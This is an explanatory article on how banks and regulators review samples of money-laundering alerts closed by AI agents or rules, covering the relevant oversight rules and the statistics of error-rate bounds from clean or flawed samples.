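# Human sample review of cases closed by AI in banking and other regulated work

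## How cases are closed by software and checked by people

In human sample review, people re-examine a sample of the cases an organisation has closed, to estimate how many it closed wrongly. Banks do this with warnings of possible money laundering, insurers with claims, and public agencies with benefit cases. The practice matters more now because software closes a growing share of cases. Vendors sell AI agents (programs, often built on a language model, that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) for work that analysts used to do by hand, and some banks already use them.

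Money laundering means passing the proceeds of crime through ordinary accounts so that the money looks lawful. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to keep records and report to the authorities. The FDIC's *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025), a chapter of a manual for bank examiners, names two reports as the main means of complying. One covers large cash transactions, and the other is the suspicious activity report (SAR), which a financial institution must file when it detects suspected crime. British banks send reports of the same name to the National Crime Agency.

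### The path of one alert

A hypothetical restaurant deposits its cash takings at a US bank. US banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000 in a day, and a common way to avoid this is to make several deposits of slightly less. The bank's transaction-monitoring system, which compares account activity with set patterns, therefore has a rule to flag three or more cash deposits of between $8,000 and $10,000 within ten days. In March the restaurant makes four such deposits within ten days, and the system creates an alert, a notice that a transaction or customer may need investigation.

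A Level 1 analyst triages the alert, taking a quick first look. The analyst compares the deposits with the account's usual activity and makes a disposition, the decision that ends a review step. The analyst can either close the alert or escalate it for fuller investigation. If the restaurant trades beside a street festival every March and made the same deposits last year, the analyst will probably close the alert. The analyst should escalate it if the deposits are new and the card takings have not changed.

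A Level 2 investigator then collects identity documents, account history, details of the people paid, device and login data, and earlier alerts, according to the payments trade publication The Paypers (2026). The investigator writes down the reasoning and either closes the case or refers it for a possible suspicious activity report (SAR). *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from the FFIEC, the council through which US bank regulators agree on examination standards, divides the same process into five components: identifying unusual activity, managing alerts, deciding on SARs, completing and filing them, and monitoring for continuing activity. These components depend on one another, so a case closed at triage never reaches the team that files SARs.

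Most alerts end in closure. FIS (2026), a US company that supplies banks with their core account and payment systems, cites industry estimates that 90 to 95% of alerts are false positives and that analysts spend 40 to 60% of investigation time assembling data before they can analyse it. These two estimates explain most of the commercial interest in automation. However, a bank ordinarily counts an alert as a false positive because somebody closed it, so the 90 to 95% includes any alerts closed by mistake.

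Software can end the restaurant's case at several points. A rule may suppress the alert before any analyst sees it, perhaps because the bank cleared the same customer for the same pattern two months earlier. A program may close the alert at triage, or an agent may run the whole Level 2 investigation and close the case. Automatic closure means any closure by software without a person deciding that case. Banks have long been tempted to use it to clear backlogs, and FFIEC tells examiners that a bank should not tailor its volume of alerts and investigations solely to its existing staff.

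### Wrongful closure, and why it stays hidden

A wrongful closure is a case that ended without the action it warranted. At a bank, it is an alert that was dismissed but should have been investigated, or an investigation that closed without the suspicious activity report (SAR) it should have led to. At an insurer, it may be a valid claim that the company denied.

A triage analyst can make two kinds of mistake, and one is much easier to discover than the other. If the analyst escalates the restaurant needlessly, a Level 2 investigator sees the street festival and closes the file. The mistake wastes some hours but comes to light almost at once. If the analyst closes the alert when the deposits really were drug money, no one else reviews the file. It goes into the archive as one more false positive, and a bank that tunes its rules on past dispositions will read it as evidence that alerts of this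 kind are safe to ignore.

The record of a closed case may also be thin. According to KPMG's summary, FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives SARs, clarified in 2025 that no rule requires an institution to document a decision not to file one. However, the examiners' manual quoted in CLA's *AML Software and SAR Decision Making* advises banks to record their reasons whether or not they file.

Claims and benefits raise the same problem, except that a person whose claim an insurer denies, or whose benefit an agency stops, knows about it and has a reason to complain. Those complaints are an imperfect signal of error, since many people do not bother to complain or do not know how. They also miss errors in the person's favor, because hardly anyone objects when an insurer pays a claim it should have refused. Nobody appeals a dismissed money-laundering alert, because a launderer has no reason to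 object and an honest customer usually never learns of the alert.

Victims of fraud are a partial exception. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, considered a complaint from Mrs B, who said she had sent money from her Starling Bank account to an investment scam. Starling agreed that it should have intervened on the last and largest payment, and paid her over £12,000, plus £400 for delays in handling the complaint. The case came to light because she reported losing money and pursued the bank over it. In money laundering, the account holder is often part of the scheme, and the victims of the original crime may not know which bank the proceeds went through.

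### Three ways for software to close a case

The oldest arrangement is the fixed rule. Someone at the bank writes a condition, such as "suppress repeat alerts on a customer cleared within 90 days", and the system applies it to everything that fits. Reviewers can read the condition and work out in advance what it will do. But a badly chosen condition causes the same mistake every time and leaves no case file. Incomplete settings have a similar effect. Until early 2023 Starling screened its customers against only part of the UK sanctions list, one of the failings for which the FCA, the British conduct regulator, fined it nearly £29 million. A name missing from the list a bank screens against cannot trigger an alert, so there is no closed case to review.

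In the second arrangement, an AI system investigates and recommends, and a person confirms. FIS's AML Investigations Agent, which went on general sale to US banks in October 2026, works this way. FIS developed the agent with help from Anthropic, and it uses Anthropic's Claude models. The agent first compares the alert with the type of customer, the account's history and the behaviour the bank expects. Then it gathers the evidence and explains to the analyst why the activity does or does not look normal. According to FIS, every output is a recommendation, every statement links to the record it came from, and no case can close without an analyst's explicit confirmation. The system logs the recommendation, the reasoning and the analyst's final decision. FIS (2026) had already said when it announced the project that May that investigators would remain in control of every decision.

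It is harder to tell how much the analyst will decide. Amalgamated Bank, a New York bank that helped to design the agent and is now deploying it, projects that it will cut Level 1 review time by more than 90% and Level 2 investigation time by about 98%. The Paypers (2026) notes that these projections come from the bank's analysis of its own workflows, not from live use. FIS does not say how long these reviews and investigations take now. If a Level 2 investigation takes five hours, a 98% cut would leave the investigator six minutes for the whole case, including any independent thought. Faster document assembly could account for only part of that saving, because assembly takes 40 to 60% of investigation time by FIS's figures. The rest would have to come from time spent on analysis.

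The savings that banks have already seen look more modest. McKinsey puts them at more than 40% of human processing time in transaction-monitoring investigations, according to *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*, The Tribune's October 2026 account of McKinsey's report. McKinsey also found that AI agents' reports were more complete than analysts' when it measured both against predefined checklists. Completeness is useful, but a report can satisfy the whole checklist and still reach the wrong disposition. McKinsey wants people to keep responsibility for the decision, and Commerzbank's chief credit risk officer told the firm that "all judgments remain with our team".

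The third arrangement leaves the decision to the AI. Starling, a British bank without branches, has deployed an agent that investigates an alert from the bank's monitoring systems, writes an audit trail of how it reached its decision, and issues the decision, all within 17 seconds. The Paypers reported the deployment in October 2026. Starling built the agent into its own core banking engine, so the agent can use live account data without waiting for other systems to send it. Bernadette Smith, the bank's chief customer and banking officer, expects financial crime work to depend on such agents rather than on larger teams of analysts.

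Starling has not disclosed how far people review the agent's decisions. It also hasn't published alert volumes, false-positive rates, how long investigations took before the agent was introduced, or whether the agent runs on an outside company's language model. From what is known, people might confirm each closure after the agent has decided, which would make Starling's arrangement closer to FIS's than it looks. They might instead check a sample, or see only the cases the agent escalates.

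In May 2026, some months before news of the agent, Starling's head of AI advocacy, Oscar Barlow, described the bank's policy on accountability for AI on a podcast that Cambridge Judge Business School's *Artificial Intelligence for Everybody* (2026) summarises. The bank holds the person who uses an AI tool responsible for the result, and staff may not justify acting against a customer by pointing to the AI's output alone. This makes sense for an employee who consults a tool, but it is less clear who the user is when an alert goes straight from one system to another and comes back decided. Presumably some manager is responsible for the agent as a whole, but that manager would be answering for thousands of decisions without having made each one.

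At 17 seconds an alert, a single copy of such an agent working without a break would decide about 5,000 alerts a day. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need about 850 hours to review one day's output. A bank must therefore either employ enough people to confirm every decision, which would give back much of the saving, or have people review a sample.

### Who checks the closures

Banks check their own work in three layers, and different people own each.

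In quality control, the operating team checks individual cases, usually before the decision is final, to get each one right. For example, a team leader reads the analyst's note on the restaurant, sees that nobody looked at last year's deposits, and sends it back. The head of the investigations team is responsible for quality control.

In quality assurance, a reviewer draws a sample of last month's closed cases, works out what each disposition should have been, and reports how often the team or the software got it wrong. The aim is to estimate the error rate among the cases the reviewer did not open, though correcting the sampled cases is also useful. A compliance function outside the investigations team usually does this work, but in smaller banks the two can be less independent than they should be.

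Independent testing covers the whole compliance programme, including quality assurance. Internal auditors or an outside firm do the testing, and they must not be involved in running the programme. They would check whether the quality assurance team drew its sample properly and whether anyone acted on its findings.

Usage of the terms "quality control" and "quality assurance" varies. *The Cinderella Effect* (2025), by the consultancy Ankura, puts all checking of cases under quality control and keeps "quality assurance" for the design of policies, training and systems. Ankura describes ordinary practice as a hastily assembled sampling programme in which a junior analyst reviews 2% of cases, finds problems everyone already knew about, and writes a report that few people read. It offers no data for this claim, and because it sells software for this work, it has a strong incentive to make current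 practice look bad. Still, it identifies a real weakness, which is that a bank can run a review every month and learn nothing from it.

Ankura's AI system can also check people's work, reversing the usual arrangement. It can reinvestigate an alert that a human investigator closed and explain where and why the two conclusions differ. If a bank used similar models to close alerts and to check those closures, both might miss the same problems. At Ankura, a person validates every disposition.

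Automation changes what each layer of review does. When an AI agent recommends a decision and an analyst confirms it, the confirmation serves as quality control, but it is useful only if the analyst would sometimes disagree. When the agent decides alone, nobody checks the case before it closes, and the quality assurance reviewer may be the first person to read it. If the reviewer's sample doesn't include the case, quite possibly no one will read it. Alerts that a fixed rule suppressed are even less likely to be reviewed, because a sample of closed cases will miss them unless the bank logs them as closures.

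### Counting the errors

Every case has a disposition and a right answer, which gives four possible results. The table uses invented numbers for a bank with 10,000 alerts, 600 of which needed action.

| | Case needed action | Case needed no action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System escalated it** | 540 correct escalations | 460 needless escalations | 1,000 |
| **System closed it** | 60 wrongful closures | 8,940 correct closures | 9,000 |
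| **Total** | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

The closure error rate is the share of closed cases that the system closed wrongly. Statisticians call it the false omission rate.

closure error rate = wrongful closures ÷ all closures = 60 ÷ 9,000 ≈ 0.67%

Recall is the share of all the cases needing action that the system escalated.

recall = correct escalations ÷ all cases needing action = 540 ÷ 600 = 90%

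Both figures describe the same 60 mistakes. An error in one closure out of 150 sounds much better than a failure to act on one in ten of the cases that needed action. The figures differ so much because few alerts need action. A program that closed all 10,000 alerts would have a recall of zero, but its closure error rate would be only 6%, so its owner could truthfully report that 94% of its closures were correct.

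A sample of closed cases yields an estimate of the closure error rate directly. Recall takes another step, since the bank must scale the rate up to all its closures and set the result beside the escalations that proved correct:

recall = correct escalations ÷ (correct escalations + closure error rate × number of closures)

Small mistakes in estimating the closure error rate matter. If the true rate were 2% instead of 0.67%, with the same 9,000 closures and 540 correct escalations, there would be 180 wrongful closures and recall would drop to 75%. A reviewer who reads 100 closed files would expect to find two mistakes at the 2% rate and either none or one at the 0.67% rate, a difference that luck alone could easily produce.

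The table also omits laundering that no rule picked up, because it starts from alerts. It omits suppressed alerts too if the bank does not count them. If a fixed rule had suppressed another 2,000 alerts, 60 of which needed action, recall over everything the system flagged would be 540 out of 660, or about 82%, but the bank would still report 90%.

Banks seldom learn whether a customer was laundering money, so in practice a second person's judgement on the same file decides whether a case "needed action". The right answer also depends on the step under review. The triage analyst who sees unexplained cash deposits and flat card takings is right to escalate the restaurant, even if the Level 2 investigator then finds a sound explanation and is right to close the case. A bank that scored triage only by whether a SAR followed would count that escalation as a mistake, and would teach its analysts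 or its software to close more cases.

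## What the rules require

US banking rules concern reporting rather than closing. A closure breaks the law when it leaves a required report unfiled.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, requires them to file a SAR within 30 days of detecting the facts that call for one. A bank must file, for instance, if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that someone arranged transactions totalling $5,000 or more to evade Bank Secrecy Act rules. The OCC's *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019) explains that regulators chose this wording to build in a duty of due diligence. A bank therefore generally has to review transactions to find out whether they are suspicious.

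The test may not depend on an employee having read the file. Suppose an agent closes the restaurant's alert even though the bank's records show that card takings never rose. The bank arguably had reason to suspect structuring (splitting deposits to avoid the cash report), even if nobody noticed.

Banks must also run a compliance programme and have it independently tested. In 1992 Congress let the Treasury set minimum standards for these programmes, including "an independent audit function to test programs", and in 2001 it made the programmes compulsory. FinCEN (2026) recounts this history in its proposal for a new programme rule. The current rule for banks does not specify how many closed alerts the testers should read, or whether they need to read any.

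A 2020 law added a rule that the duty to establish, maintain and enforce the programme stays with "persons in the United States" whom regulators can supervise. The rule probably does not stop a bank from using an AI agent, since banks already used plenty of software when Congress passed it. But it makes it hard for a bank to pass responsibility for a bad closure to the company that built the agent.

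### What examiners look at

Examiners sample closed cases, and FFIEC's procedures give them two ways to find one that was wrongly closed. They can pick customer accounts, obtain two or three months of statements, and look for unusual activity themselves. They then check whether the bank's monitoring system detected what they found. This could uncover the restaurant's deposits even if a fixed rule had suppressed the alert, because the examiner starts from the account. Examiners also sample the bank's decisions to file or not to file a SAR, and judge whether each was reasonable, timely and adequately documented.

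The procedures set no minimum sample size. Examiners choose the size by considering weaknesses in the bank's monitoring, its overall risk, earlier findings, recent mergers, any questions raised by its SARs, and how well auditors or other independent parties have already reviewed the work. They must write down the factors they used and keep a list of the accounts. The procedures also set no error rate at which a bank fails. The examiner judges whether the bank's policies and processes meet the requirements.

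These requirements bind examiners, not banks. Banks still have a reason to review their own closed cases well, because an examiner who trusts that review can justify a smaller sample.

### The bank that automated its reports

In February 2019 a bank, whose name the OCC withheld, asked whether it could file structuring reports straight from alerts. Software would write the narrative and no one would investigate first. In Interpretive Letter 1166, issued that September, the OCC agreed, on the basis of safeguards that the bank had mostly proposed itself:

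- The alert must concern only possible structuring, by a US consumer customer. If there is an alert for anything else, a person investigates.
- The customer must have no earlier SAR. An earlier alert that the bank closed without filing does not count against the customer.
- There must be no other high-risk activity close to the deposits, such as wires to or from certain countries.
- If any new alert appears within 90 days of the report, a person reviews both the old and the new transactions.
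- If a law enforcement agency asks for the data behind a report, a person investigates and amends the report where necessary.
- After filing, staff manually review a subset of the automated reports, correct any that are deficient, and use the results to improve the process.
- The bank keeps the whole process under regular review and makes sure its controls keep up if it extends the automation.

The bank had offered the manual sampling for a trial period. The OCC wrote that the bank's governance of the new process should include such testing, but neither side specified the size of the "subset". The OCC refused to promise to hold off on penalties while the bank experimented. It also left FinCEN to decide whether automated reports complied with FinCEN's rules and qualified for the legal protection banks normally have when they file.

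This is weak authority for closing cases automatically, because the bank automated the filing of reports. A software mistake would usually produce an unnecessary or incomplete report. Human reviewers sampled filed reports to check whether they lacked information, so they could not have found a money launderer whose alert the bank had dismissed.

The OCC's reasoning also makes closure look harder to automate than filing. Structuring is comparatively easy to spot, it argued, because the amounts and timing of deposits can themselves give a reason for suspicion. A departure from the customer's usual activity might need a person to look at it. In a footnote the OCC added that a bank may rebut a suspicion of structuring "through a manual investigation", which is what the triage analyst does on finding the street festival. (The restaurant would not have qualified for the scheme anyway, since it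 is a business.)

However, the OCC based its view on how complex the judgement was, and did not say that a person must always make it. A bank with good test results for an AI agent could therefore argue that the agent now handles judgements that software could not handle in 2019, but the letter does not give the bank permission to let the agent make them.

### The guidance that leaves out agents

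Model risk is the risk of harm from decisions that rely on the output of a model that is wrong or misused. The main US guidance on it for 15 years was SR 11-7, issued in 2011. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new guidance as most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The OCC issued its version as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), in which it also withdrew a 2021 statement on how the old guidance applied to anti-money-laundering systems.

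The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative AI and, as the press has reported, AI agents. A footnote calls both "novel and rapidly evolving" and puts them outside the guidance's scope. The main text also excludes "deterministic rule-based processes" with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Other kinds of AI remain covered.

The guidance therefore does not cover the oldest way of closing cases by software, a rule set by judgment, such as a manager's decision to suppress repeat alerts for 90 days. It may cover the same rule if the bank chose the 90 days by statistical analysis of past alerts. It covers a conventional machine-learning model that scores each alert, with the bank closing everything below a cut-off. It does not cover the newest way, an agent built on a language model, even if the agent closes the same alerts.

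For the systems it covers, the Federal Reserve's guidance describes several practices that resemble sample review. Banks generally validate a model before first use and monitor it afterwards. They compare its outputs with what happened, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis, and consider adjusting or rebuilding a model that performs outside "established performance thresholds", which the bank sets itself. People with enough expertise, independence and standing to force a change should challenge the model. The same principles apply to models bought from vendors, even when the vendor keeps the code secret.

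In anti-money-laundering work, outcomes analysis usually has to rely on a second reviewer's judgement of the closed case, so the evidence about the model depends partly on how good that reviewer is.

The guidance is not compulsory, and the agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. A bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance's scope, including agents. Banks must still report suspicious activity and have the programme tested, whatever technology closes the alert.

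The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that this leaves bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. That was a fair description in April, when the agencies said they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

### What examiners began asking about agents

According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, lists of documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI. A month later, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Khaleej Times, cited unnamed people who said that federal regulators were asking banks whether they could track and audit an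 AI agent's decisions and whether people remained involved in the important ones. The questions centred on uses such as cybersecurity, and the regulators declined to comment.

The OCC then published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners, on 4 November. The title comes from the name that US federal agencies now use for artificial intelligence, so it does not indicate how capable a bank's software is. The framework concentrates on the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out, and it creates no new requirements.

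The part of the OCC's framework most useful for case closure covers human oversight. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* explains that the OCC distinguishes two arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person approves each output or action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person actively monitors it and can step in. In either case, the reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or halt what the system does, and merely clicking a button to approve may not count as meaningful oversight.

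Capacity may be the hardest of these to supply. An analyst with six minutes for a case that used to take hours may have the authority to disagree with the agent but lack the time to judge whether they should. Someone who reviews a sample of last month's closures does not fit either arrangement well, because they neither approved the closures nor watched them happen. Sample review fits better under what the OCC calls assurance, which covers testing, documentation and independent review.

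How much control a system needs depends on what happens when it fails, how independently it acts, and whether anyone can reverse the result. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes four illustrative tiers, from tools under full human control to critical uses with high consumer or financial impact. It lists systems that release fraud holds among the higher-consequence uses. Releasing a hold resembles closing an alert because software decides that a suspicious payment may go ahead.

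It is hard to judge whether dismissing an alert is a reversible decision. The bank can reopen the file at any time, but the money may be gone before anyone has a reason to do so.

The OCC also considers what banks should do after a failure harms customers. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that banks may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and independently verify that the correction is complete. For closed cases, this would mean that a reviewer who finds a wrongly denied claim in the sample should correct it and also look for other claims that the same fault affected.

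### FinCEN's unfinished rewrite

FinCEN proposed its new programme rule on 10 April 2026, after not finalising a 2024 version. The rule would cover banks, casinos, insurance companies and eight other kinds of institution, and FinCEN says it aims to make programmes more effective. It would keep the four traditional components, including independent testing.

Comments closed on 9 June. The other banking agencies jointly proposed matching rules in April, and the Federal Reserve published its own proposal in July. In late October, Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the banking agencies' rules as proposals, so banks remain under the existing programme rules.

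If the agencies adopt the proposals, they would concentrate supervision and enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures rather than "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. An agent that misjudges every restaurant near a festival for the same reason looks like a systemic failure, but a small sample may include only one of those errors, which would look as isolated as one analyst's misjudgment of one restaurant. Before calling an error isolated, a bank would have to go back and look for others like it.

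### Europe, Britain and Singapore

European Union law focuses more on the person a decision affects. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has deferred these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III.

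Alert triage at a bank is probably not one of those uses. Annex III covers assessments of people's creditworthiness, except by systems that detect financial fraud, and it has no entry for banks' anti-money-laundering checks. It also covers certain AI systems used by or for law enforcement authorities, but that category probably does not extend to a bank looking for launderers, because the Act's recitals exclude even the administrative analysis done by financial intelligence units, the public bodies that receive banks' reports. Annex III does list software that decides whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, and software for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, though the insurance entry does not mention claims handling.

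Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. When a firm relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

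This helps people when software denies their insurance claims. It does little about dismissed money-laundering alerts, because nobody contests them. Adding a person at the end also doesn't always take a decision outside Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on the score. An AI agent's recommendation might raise the same problem if analysts nearly always confirm it.

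Article 76(5) of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, lets banks use automated processes and AI to make decisions, but requires "meaningful human intervention" in certain ones. These include taking on, refusing or keeping a customer, and changing how closely the bank checks one. Closing an alert is not on the list. Because the customer usually stays after an alert is dismissed, a strict reader could call the dismissal a decision to keep the customer. That reading would require human intervention in every closure, and it seems too broad.

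Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets software alone make significant decisions in more cases, provided that people can obtain human intervention and contest the result. It treats a decision as solely automated when there is no "meaningful human involvement", so a nominal approval would not exempt a decision from these safeguards. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on AI risk management guidelines that would have financial institutions rate each AI use by its impact, complexity and how heavily they rely on it, and match their controls, including human oversight, to the rating.

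### Whether to fix a number

Compliance specialists often say that no US regulator sets a minimum sample of closed alerts or a tolerated error rate, and this is true of the main federal texts. FFIEC gives examiners factors to weigh, the OCC's 2019 letter refers to a "subset", and the April guidance leaves performance thresholds to the bank. According to Greenberg Traurig, the OCC's November framework has no mandatory scoring formula and assigns no fixed controls to its tiers. An enforcement order can still require a specific review at an individual bank, and US rules specify samples in some other fields, such as medical laboratories and public benefits.

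The best reason to set a minimum sample is that reviewing closures costs money and a bank gains little from finding its own mistakes. A bank that reads very few files will report few errors, and examiners have no agreed figure to show that it should have read more. FinCEN received 111 comments on an earlier consultation in 2020, and some commenters complained that unclear or inconsistent expectations from examiners made it hard to decide where to put resources. But commenters also wanted requirements tailored to each institution's size and activities, which a single number would not provide.

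A fixed percentage would be an especially poor choice. At 2%, a bank that closes 500 alerts a month would review 10, too few to learn much from. A bank that closes 500,000 would review 10,000, perhaps more than it needs. A fixed count would suit both banks better, but it could still miss a fault confined to one product or one type of customer. Banks might also treat any minimum as all that regulators expect.

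A tolerated error rate has a different weakness because banks could meet it without catching any more crime. If the invented bank in the earlier table widened its rules to produce another 9,000 harmless alerts and closed them all correctly, its closure error rate would halve from 0.67% to 0.33%, but it would still miss the same 60 cases. The bank could also lower the reported rate by using reviewers who rarely disagree with the software. Extra harmless alerts would not help it meet a target for recall, but using such reviewers still could.

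Publishing an acceptable rate of missed suspicious activity reports (SARs) would also be legally difficult for a regulator. The duty to file SARs has no allowance for misses, and a published rate would in effect create one. Yet a regulator that pursues only significant or systemic failures already tolerates some errors, without stating how many.

A better rule would make each bank state in advance what error rate its sample is large enough to detect, why it chose that rate, and what it will do if the sample suggests a higher one. Banks of different sizes could then choose different samples, and an examiner could check whether each sample is large enough to detect the stated rate. The April guidance comes close when it refers to thresholds a bank has set for its own models, but it is voluntary and does not cover agents.

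## How many closed cases must be reviewed

Before reviewing a sample of its closed cases, a bank can calculate how high the error rate could be without the sample revealing it. Suppose a bank receives 105,000 alerts a month. Its AI agent escalates 5,000 of them, including 800 that need escalation, and closes the other 100,000, including 200 that it should have escalated.

closure error rate = 200 ÷ 100,000 = 0.2%

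recall = 800 ÷ (800 + 200) = 80%

So 99.8% of the 100,000 closures were correct, but the agent closed one in five of the cases that needed action. The bank can only estimate the number of wrongly closed cases, 200 in this example, by having people read a sample of the closed files.

The simplest way to choose those files is by simple random sampling, in which a random number generator gives every closed case the same chance of selection. The figures here also assume that reviewers recognise every wrongful closure they read. In practice reviewers miss some, so real samples provide weaker evidence than these figures imply.

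### When the reviewers find no errors

Say the bank reviews 500 closed cases. Each file has a 99.8% chance of being a correct closure, so the chance that all 500 are correct is

0.998^500 ≈ 0.37

In 37% of months, reviewers who check a random sample of 500 cases will find none of the 200 that the agent wrongly closed. Software tends to repeat the same mistake, but that doesn't change the percentage. It would be the same if all 200 cases were restaurants near street festivals.

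How bad could the agent be if the reviewers find nothing? The usual method is to look for the highest error rate at which a clean sample would still turn up 5% of the time. Calling that rate p,

(1 − p)^500 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.6%

If reviewers find no errors in a random sample of 500 closed cases, the upper 95% bound on the error rate is about 0.6%. Among 100,000 closed cases, that rate would mean 600 wrongful closures. If the agent correctly flagged 800 other cases for action, its recall would be 800 ÷ (800 + 600), or 57%. A clean sample of 500 is therefore consistent with a perfect agent and also with one that misses more than four in ten of the cases that need action.

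The same calculation gives a shortcut for a sample of any size n. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and the bound is about 3/n.

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) quoted it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, and urged surgeons to use it. Several surgical teams had published series of keyhole operations in which no patient lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Eypasch and colleagues calculated that the true risk could still be as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another, much smaller one. The rule is fairly accurate even for 20 operations, where it gives an upper limit of 15% and the exact answer is 14%.

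The table applies the rule to the invented bank. The last column gives the chance that the bank gets a clean sample of that size if its true error rate is 0.2%.

| Cases reviewed, none wrong | Upper 95% bound on error rate | Wrongful closures at that rate | Recall at that rate | Chance of a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 | 21% | 82% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 | 57% | 37% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 200 | 80% | 5% |
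| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 89% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 | 96% | almost none |

Showing that an error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 reviews with no errors. This bank would almost never get that result, because 3,000 of its closed files contain six wrongful closures on average. Even an agent with an error rate of 0.02%, a tenth of this bank's, would produce a sample of 3,000 with no errors only 55% of the time. A bank that wants to prove a low error rate should therefore expect to find some errors and plan a sample large enough to allow for them.

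### When the reviewers find some

The method also works when the sample contains errors. The bank finds the highest error rate at which a sample of that size would still contain that many errors or fewer 5% of the time. This rate is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) traces the rule of three to this limit.

If the 500 files include one wrongful closure, the best estimate of the error rate is 0.2%, which matches the true rate. But the upper bound is about 0.95%, or 945 wrongful closures, so recall could be as low as 46%. If the bank reviews 3,000 files and finds six errors, the estimate is again 0.2%, but the upper bound falls to about 0.39%. The bank can then claim recall of at least 67%, when its true recall is 80%. At ten minutes a file, reviewing 3,000 files takes 500 hours.

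US bank examiners use the same mathematics. The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a booklet for its examiners, gives this formula for the number of files to read:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

C is the confidence level, and p is the tolerance rate. The examiner wants to show that the bank's error rate is no higher than p. With a tolerance rate of 1%, the examiner must review 299 files for 95% confidence and 459 for 99%. If the 299 files contain one error, the upper bound on the error rate in the booklet's tables rises from 1% to 1.58%, and with two errors it rises to 2.09%.

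The booklet covers everything from loan files to consumer disclosures, and the lowest tolerance rate in its tables is 1%. That is too high to be much use for closed alerts. If the invented bank had an error rate of 1% and still made its 800 correct escalations, it would miss 1,000 cases and its recall would be 44%. Examiners who need a lower rate have to ask the OCC's economists for help. The law allows no exceptions to the duty to file suspicious activity reports. For rules of this kind, the booklet tells examiners to choose a sufficiently small rate, since only a review of every file could show that there were no exceptions.

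The rules for company auditors are similar. The PCAOB, which sets standards for auditors of US public companies, gives an example in *AS 2315*, its standard on audit sampling. An auditor who can tolerate a control failing in 5% of cases checks 60 items. If the auditor finds no failures, they may conclude that the risk of a true failure rate above 5% is acceptably low. If they find two or more, they may conclude that the risk is too high, even though two out of 60 is only 3.3%. A bank could overlook this risk in its closed cases if it simply checked whether the error rate in the sample was below the rate it tolerates.

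Files that reviewers cannot judge also affect the bound. The PCAOB says auditors should ordinarily count an item as a failure if they cannot test it by the planned method or another. Suppose the records are missing for five of the bank's 500 files and the other 495 are fine. The bank will report a bound of 0.6% if it leaves those five out, and about 2.1% if it counts them as errors.

None of these bounds applies if somebody picks the files by judgement. The OCC lets examiners do this to look for particular problems, but they may report only what they found, such as five errors in 24 loans, and may not estimate an error rate for the remaining files. They also may not change the tolerance rate or the confidence level after selecting the files. A bank needs similar limits on repeating a review. If it drew a fresh 500 files each time it disliked the result and kept only the best sample, it would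 have about a 75% chance of getting a sample with no errors within three tries.

### What the bank already knows

The 95% means that if the agent's error rate were 0.6% or more, a clean sample of 500 would turn up at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the error rate is below 0.6%. To calculate that chance, the bank also needs a prior, which is an estimate of how likely different error rates were before the review.

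*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people should use what they already know, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Suppose the bank reviewed 500 files a month for a year and found 12 errors in 6,000, then found none in the next month's 500. The last month alone gives an estimated error rate of zero and an upper bound of 0.6%, and both are misleading. All 13 months together give an estimate of about 0.18% and an upper bound of 0.3%.

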